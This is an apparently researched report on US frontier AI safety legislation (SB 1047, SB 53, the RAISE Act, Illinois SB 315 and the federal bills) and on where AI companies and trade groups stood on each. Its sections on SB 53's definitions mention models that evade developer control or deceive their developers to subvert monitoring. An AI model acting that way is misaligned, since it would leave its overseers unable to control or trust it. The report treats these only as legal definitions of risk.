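# Industry positions on frontier AI transparency and whistleblower legislation

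## What do these laws require, and of whom?

Frontier AI legislation is a group of American laws and bills, written since 2024, covering the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most require developers to publish how they check their models for catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the government. Several also forbid developers to punish staff who raise concerns, or require them to hire an outside auditor. As of December 2026, three states have such a law: California, New York and Illinois. Congress has bills but has not enacted any.

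AI companies, their investors and their trade associations have lobbied on different sides of this legislation from the start. Much of their disagreement is about details, such as who counts as a large developer or how many hours a company has to report an accident, so this report covers those details first.

### Which companies the laws reach

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the template for these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

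*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are an example. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that shapes how the model behaves), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

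Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a very big company counts as large.

The act deliberately covers few companies. In its findings, the legislature says it wants to track the risks of the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The act uses computing power as a rough but practical proxy for capability. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions, and it lists criteria for a good one: a company can tell before training whether the law covers it, the test is simple, and outsiders can verify the answer. A computing threshold does well on the first criterion because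 developers plan their computing budgets in advance. It tracks danger less well because better methods let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. The legislature more or less concedes this in its findings, where it says that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need another law.

### What SB 53 makes a developer do

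Most of the duties hang on the phrase *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm also has to come by one of three routes:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
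- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover job losses, biased hiring decisions, or information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

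A large frontier developer must write a safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"), publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which it thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the security of unreleased *model weights* (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the risk that a model will get around oversight while the company is using it internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

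SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify which mitigations are adequate. A company could write a lax framework and still obey the law, as long as the framework covered all ten matters and the company followed it, though the framework would be public. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to violate its own framework by requiring the company to "comply with" it.

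Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a **transparency report** before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may include this information in the system card, a technical document that many already publish with new models. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

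SB 53 does not require developers to undergo a third-party audit. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the report must state the extent of their involvement. On the plain wording, a developer that had used no third parties could say so.

A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

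**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

This act defines an incident more narrowly than the term's ordinary meaning. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, even if the harm is only property damage. The only listed event that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. So if someone copied the weights of a frontier model and no harm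 had yet resulted, the developer would apparently have nothing to report under this act.

**Confidential risk summaries.** Companies use their newest models internally, often before anyone outside has seen them. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from that internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are the incident reports and whistleblower reports. From January 2027 the public gets annual digests of the incidents and the whistleblower reports, with names removed and figures aggregated, but the act provides no digest of the internal-use summaries.

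The whistleblower provisions bar a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for certain disclosures, or from using a contract or policy to prevent them. AGORA's copy of the act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," a group that lawmakers narrowed before passage. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The provisions cover disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists.

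Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter, withholding each disclosure from any officer or director it accuses. In court, the employee must show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Staff outside the covered group keep whatever protection California's general whistleblower statute gives them.

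**Fines.** Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for companies above it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents to the state, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

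### How the other texts compare

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it, chiefly because it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. The table compares it with the later texts.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Thresholds | Third-party audit | Whistleblower clause | Penalty |
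|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Annual | Yes, including contractors | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, 30% for repeats, mainly where a violation caused harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None | Yes, for staff who handle critical-incident risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
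| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Follows California | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation (but see below on repeats) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Follows California | Annual, from January 1, 2028 | Yes, with confidential channels | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in May 2025 | None by computing power or revenue | None | Yes; this is its whole purpose | Remedies for the worker: reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
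| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal), July text | House bill; a sponsor is rewriting it | Over 10^26 operations, then two tiers by spending and revenue | Annual for large developers; licensed verification for the largest | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was rewritten the most. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance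 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the remaining differences, chiefly that New York gives broad power to write and enforce rules to its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. New York also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, though Hochul's office had spoken in December 2025 of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

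Illinois followed the same template but added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which no state had required before (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*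 (2026), and Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same later date for the safety framework requirement.

The two federal bills have almost nothing in common. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects workers who report security lapses, violations of federal law or serious dangers in AI development, and requires nothing else of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It has the most elaborate oversight provisions of the six texts, but *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

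The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines its tiers differently from California's law. A developer is large if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. A laboratory that has spent billions but sold little would avoid California's heavier duties and fall into the federal large tier. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. That is a little odd, since the department must consider progress in algorithmic efficiency, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

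The list of reportable incidents is also wider. It includes unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The bill has two kinds of outside check. An annual audit checks whether a large developer did what its own safety framework promised. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that if the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, and a final order lapses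 after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. SB 53 has no comparable provisions.

If a court treated a report filed 30 days late as one violation, California's maximum fine would be $1 million. The federal maximum would be $30 million because those fines accrue daily.

### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act sets such a bar for a narrow field, prohibiting states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

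According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that deploy or use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy.

Under floor preemption, the federal statute sets a minimum, so state laws that protect the public more remain in force and weaker ones are overridden. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan's November 2026 summary of a revised bill switches to floor preemption. This raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective." That decision could be hard because, as the table shows, SB 53 has a whistleblower clause but no audit, while the July federal bill has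 audits but no whistleblower clause. Comparing the two provision by provision would give a different answer from comparing them as wholes.

States also preempt local rules. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state. California made one accommodation for federal rules. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty as well.

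### How a position gets on the record

In California, companies and groups send letters to the committee hearing a bill, and the staff analysis lists the bill's supporters, its opponents and its "source," meaning the organizations that sponsored it. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

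*Support* and *oppose* have their ordinary meanings. *Oppose unless amended* means that the organization's letter names changes to the bill and commits to dropping its opposition, or even supporting the bill, if the bill's author makes them. The letter is partly an objection and partly a first offer in a negotiation. *Neutral* means that the organization does not ask legislators to vote either way, often because it has won enough amendments to withdraw its opposition. A move from oppose to neutral is not an endorsement, but it can matter a great deal to an undecided legislator.

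Illinois records positions on bills through witness slips, on which a person or organization registers as a proponent, an opponent or as having no position. In New York, interested groups circulate memoranda for or against a bill. Congress has no standard list of positions, so researchers have to rely on letters, testimony, company statements and the endorsements that a bill's sponsors choose to publish. Federal lobbying disclosures identify the bills a company lobbied on, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took.

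Many companies speak mainly through trade associations, but membership alone is weak evidence of what any one company wants. An association's letter commits only the association. Its members may have disagreed among themselves, or let the group say something they would not say under their own names. A company may also belong to two associations that take different positions.

Silence is even weaker evidence of a group's position. In July 2026 Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organizations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a large trade group, was not among them. The list doesn't show whether the association disliked the bill, was undecided, or was never invited to comment.

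Timing also matters, because both bills changed before they became law. SB 53 dates from January 2025, but the amendments that turned it into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came on September 5, and Newsom signed it 24 days later. A letter from that spring therefore concerned a different text. The RAISE Act changed even more. Anyone who endorsed its early drafts was endorsing third-party audits and whistleblower protections, neither of which is in the law that takes effect in January 2027.

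## How did California's two bills divide the industry?

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's bills. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and most of the large AI companies that took a public position opposed it. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Anthropic endorsed that bill, its main rivals took no formal position, and trade associations did most of the arguing.

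The Assembly's Appropriations Committee heavily amended SB 1047 in mid-August 2024, so letters from June and July concern a harsher bill than the one that reached Governor Newsom.

### The case against SB 1047

Meta lets anyone download and modify its Llama language models, and users had done so more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta has little control over what people do with these models, so a law that holds developers responsible for later misuse would expose Meta to more legal risk than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

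In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist." The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter at length. Sherman argued that nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases.

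Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI development. Microsoft also sent a lengthy letter, and The Markup counts it among the opponents. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that vague language could "kill California tech" and that developers might go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

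The jail claim came from a provision that, at that point, required developers to certify their models' risks to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that perjury means lying, so an honest mistake would not send anyone to prison. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made a better version of the argument in a letter of August 2. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that perjury requires willfulness, but pointed out that executives would be swearing to guesses about what a new model might enable. Lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless.

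The firm's claim that the bill would catch startups is weaker. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several startups it had funded had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on a single training run. In its letter, the firm also counted three existing models as above a second threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations. But the models had used that much computing in their whole training, while the threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered.

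A stronger argument in the same letter is that the attorney general could ask a court to shut a model down. A shutdown would make every small company that had built a product on the model lose access to it, whether or not the bill covered that company.

The letter also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, that it applied to developers with no connection to California, and that existing law already criminalized bioweapons and large cyberattacks. The last argument doesn't fully address the bill's purpose, because those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was about what the developer should have done beforehand.

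OpenAI opposed the bill on different grounds, and after the amendments. In an August 21 letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they are a matter of national security and competition with China. It also argued that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people with the right expertise, and that engineers and companies would leave California. It said states could still legislate on narrower issues, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

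Wiener responded that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since the letter mentions the bill's safety protocols and its enforcement by state agencies only to say that federal bodies should do that work. Later summaries have credited OpenAI with arguments that are not in the August letter. For example, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that later backed SB 53, writes that OpenAI objected to third-party evaluations and incident reporting.

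Trade associations were blunter. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, had opposed the bill since March, when it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would limit competition. On August 23, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) acknowledged that supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but said the amendments could not fix the bill's basic fault of regulating how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature.

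The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The California Chamber's floor alert overstated this duty by comparing the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and then holding them "automatically liable" if somebody did. Automatic liability would have been a much harsher rule than reasonable care. A few lines later, the Chamber also complained that "reasonable care" was too vague, which is a fair objection.

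Open-source groups disagreed over whether to seek changes to the bill or a veto. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote on August 8 that they shared the bill's goals but wanted changes to avoid harming open-source developers. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favors open AI development, asked for a veto. The Future of Life Institute lists the Alliance among the groups affiliated with Meta, so it wasn't wholly independent of the big companies.

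### Musk and Anthropic

Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X in late August 2024. He was the only head of a major frontier developer to back the bill without conditions, though he said it was a tough call. A year later, xAI took no public position on SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic explained its position in two long letters, a month apart. In the first, dated July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a list of changes. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core": companies should have a safety framework (the bill's term was "safety and security protocol"), be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work.

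In its letter, Anthropic objected mostly to *pre-harm enforcement*, meaning the state's power to sue a company over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody knew the right precautions well enough for a state agency to prescribe them. It said that its own framework had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous in several places when first applied to a product launch. Meta had made a similar point about missing standards, but Anthropic concluded instead that companies should write their own frameworks. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, Anthropic argued, the company should share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

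In the second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Anthropic wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom in the letter to sign the bill. The table lists Anthropic's main requests and what happened to them in the amended SB 1047 and, a year later, in SB 53.

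| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, but some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency | No such regulator |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly; the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill | Largely; fines are for failures to publish, report or follow the framework, and for false statements |
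| Let the quality of a company's framework affect its liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No; the act creates no new liability for harm |
| Remove perjury and other criminal language | Yes, on perjury | Civil penalties only |
| Drop identity checks on cloud-computing customers | No | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower clause | No | Yes |

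In 2024, Anthropic failed to get any of the changes in the last three rows, but SB 53 included all of them. In its July letter, Anthropic also asked for published frameworks that companies could redact, with the full version kept for five years, and for an exemption covering national security operations. SB 53 has the redaction rule, the five-year period and an exemption for lawful federal activity. This doesn't prove that Wiener's staff worked from Anthropic's list, because other companies and associations wanted some of the same things.

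Anthropic warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, regulation through insurance or a system of private regulators. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill has none of these. It does let the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in the framework.

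### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

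Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but he did not accept the main argument of OpenAI and several of the trade groups that frontier AI was a federal matter. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations.

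The size objection probably doesn't fully explain the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. Under SB 53, a small company with a dangerous model has lighter duties than a rich company with a similar one. The new law does require an annual review of its definitions, which addresses his demand for a law that could adapt. A likelier explanation is that a poorly chosen threshold matters less when the duties it triggers are mild.

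After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, released on June 17, 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, with public disclosure, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protection. It compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which had known that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. The report's point was that AI companies know the most about their models' dangers, and the public needs a way to find out what they know.

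SB 53 follows much of this but departs from the report on two points. The group advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model, but SB 53 includes such a threshold. The group also stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener removed the bill's audit requirement before the final vote.

### Positions on SB 53

The best record of each group's position is the analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for its September 11 hearing. It covers the text as amended on September 5 and warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

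Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the list of supporters, most of which are advocacy groups, labor organizations and research institutes. The list also includes a few smaller technology companies, such as Elicit, which makes AI research tools, and Scorecard, which runs a platform for builders of AI agents. Their founders would presumably benefit from the information produced under the law without having to produce any. In *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Elicit's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, praised the evidence the law would generate.

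The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and two other business groups registered as opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the technology trade group TechNet and the Insights Association registered as opposed unless amended. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear on the register.

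In its letter of support for SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, Anthropic said that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did. It also said that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. McKay's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that the company had three reservations: the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, developers should disclose more detail about their tests, and the rules needed room to change. The request for more detail is a shift in emphasis from July 2024, when Anthropic asked the legislature to require less precision in how companies described their testing procedures, arguing that the methods were still changing quickly.

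Anthropic's August 2024 letter said that the risks from frontier AI might in theory be best handled federally, but that California should act because Congress probably would not do so in time. Its 2025 letter makes the same argument. The Future of Life Institute therefore seems mistaken in saying that Anthropic departed from its earlier support for state action when it wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork.

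**OpenAI.** In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom about what it called harmonized regulation. In a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, it argued that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety." It asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a comparable framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had made such commitments, so it could have met the state's requirements largely through existing work.

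SB 53 meets a small part of this request through its clause on equivalent federal incident-reporting rules. A voluntary agreement with an agency would not clearly qualify, and signing the European code does not exempt a company from any of the act's requirements. OpenAI never formally opposed the bill, which was a softer position than the "OPPOSE" at the top of its 2024 letter, but its view that Washington should set the rules had hardly changed.

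Neither Google nor Meta took a public position of its own on SB 53. McKay reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said they supported "responsible regulation" without endorsing the bill. Google belongs to TechNet, and the Future of Life Institute lists TechNet's criticism under Google's name, but this at most suggests that Google shared the criticism.

The joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet shows what the organized opposition still wanted in September 2025. It thanks Wiener for recent amendments and then asks for several more:

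- The bill should cover any developer of a dangerous model, whatever its revenue.
- A developer's duties should end when an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model.
- Companies should not have to justify each redaction, or send the state summaries of internal risk assessments every three months.
- Companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and more flexibility when an investigation runs past the 15-day reporting deadline.

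It also argued that the whistleblower clause duplicated existing law.

Some of the letter is fair, especially its point about investigations, though SB 53 lets a developer file an amended report later. Other parts exaggerate. The letter says the bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers have duties too. It also describes "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error," but $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on severity.

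The first request is odd given CalChamber's position a year earlier. In its 2024 floor alert, CalChamber warned that SB 1047 would devastate startups and small businesses, but in 2025 it objected that SB 53 exempted small developers. The two positions can be reconciled, because CalChamber also complained in the 2024 alert that a test based on size would miss cheap but dangerous models. But an association worried about small companies' costs would not normally ask the legislature to put more duties on them. Removing the revenue test would also have given the law more opponents.

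### What came out between the two bills

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes both bills in enough detail to compare them duty by duty.

SB 1047 would have tied a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the care it had taken, and allowed penalties where a model caused death, injury or property damage. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a repeat, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million regardless of the model's cost and creates no new liability for harm.

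The 2024 opponents attacked this provision most. Meta's argument about open models and CalChamber's engine analogy were both based on it, and Andreessen Horowitz devoted a section of its letter to it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech." On this issue, the 2025 joint letter contains only a request for clarity about modified models.

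SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has neither rule and leaves release decisions to the company's own framework. CalChamber and Andreessen Horowitz both used the phrase "kill switch" in their 2024 letters, but the 2025 objections contain no equivalent.

**Audits.** SB 1047 required independent audits of compliance. Andreessen Horowitz objected that auditors had no agreed standards to audit against, and Anthropic worried that state rules for auditors might bring back prescriptive regulation in another form. Wiener included audits starting in 2030 in SB 53, but removed them in the September amendments. Those amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited several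 kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone had been harmed. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's recent narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's emphasis on disclosure and in some ways expanded it. SB 1047 would have made redacted records available to the public and let the attorney general ask for the full versions. SB 53 made publication the central duty and added confidential summaries of risk from internal use. By September 2025, most of the remaining disputes concerned these duties and how the state would enforce them.

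The companies and associations objected more to the bill that could make them pay for a catastrophe or stop a release than to the one that made them publish information. The correlation is fairly strong, but other things had also changed by 2025. The leading developers had more experience with safety frameworks, which made a duty to publish one less burdensome. Newsom had convened a working group whose conclusions supported disclosure, so opposing mandatory disclosure altogether meant disagreeing with the governor's own experts.

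Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) opposed both bills. In a letter urging a veto of SB 1047, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and CTA argued that federal bodies should handle frontier AI safety (SIIA and CTA, 2024). CTA registered its opposition to SB 53 a year later, even though the liability and shutdown provisions were gone. Groups like these seem to have objected to state regulation of AI models itself, and no plausible compromise on the details would have won their support.

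### After the signing

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and several companies that had not registered a position on the bill then commented on it. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed it. A company risks little by praising a bill that has already become law, so these statements are weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's endorsement before the vote.

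Andreessen Horowitz was less supportive. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said the law included some thoughtful provisions for startups but still regulated how companies develop AI, which could slow innovation and entrench the biggest firms. The firm had made the same complaint to Wiener in August 2024, arguing that American technology regulation had traditionally begun only once a product reached consumers.

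### The subpoenas

On October 10, 2025, after SB 53 had passed, Nathan Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors. He said the subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using its court fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

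Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, answered on X the same day. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know why Encode had joined in and who was paying for it, and that such subpoenas were a normal part of litigation.

Each account explains part of what happened. A company defending itself against a rival can reasonably ask whether that rival is funding an organization that has filed against it, but it is much less clear why that would require messages about a state transparency bill. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group on the committee's list of SB 53 supporters, also received a subpoena, although his group had filed nothing in Musk's case. He said OpenAI asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional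 offices and former employees about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment at OpenAI, publicly criticized his employer, writing that "this doesn't seem great."

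## Why do companies disagree over the later state bills?

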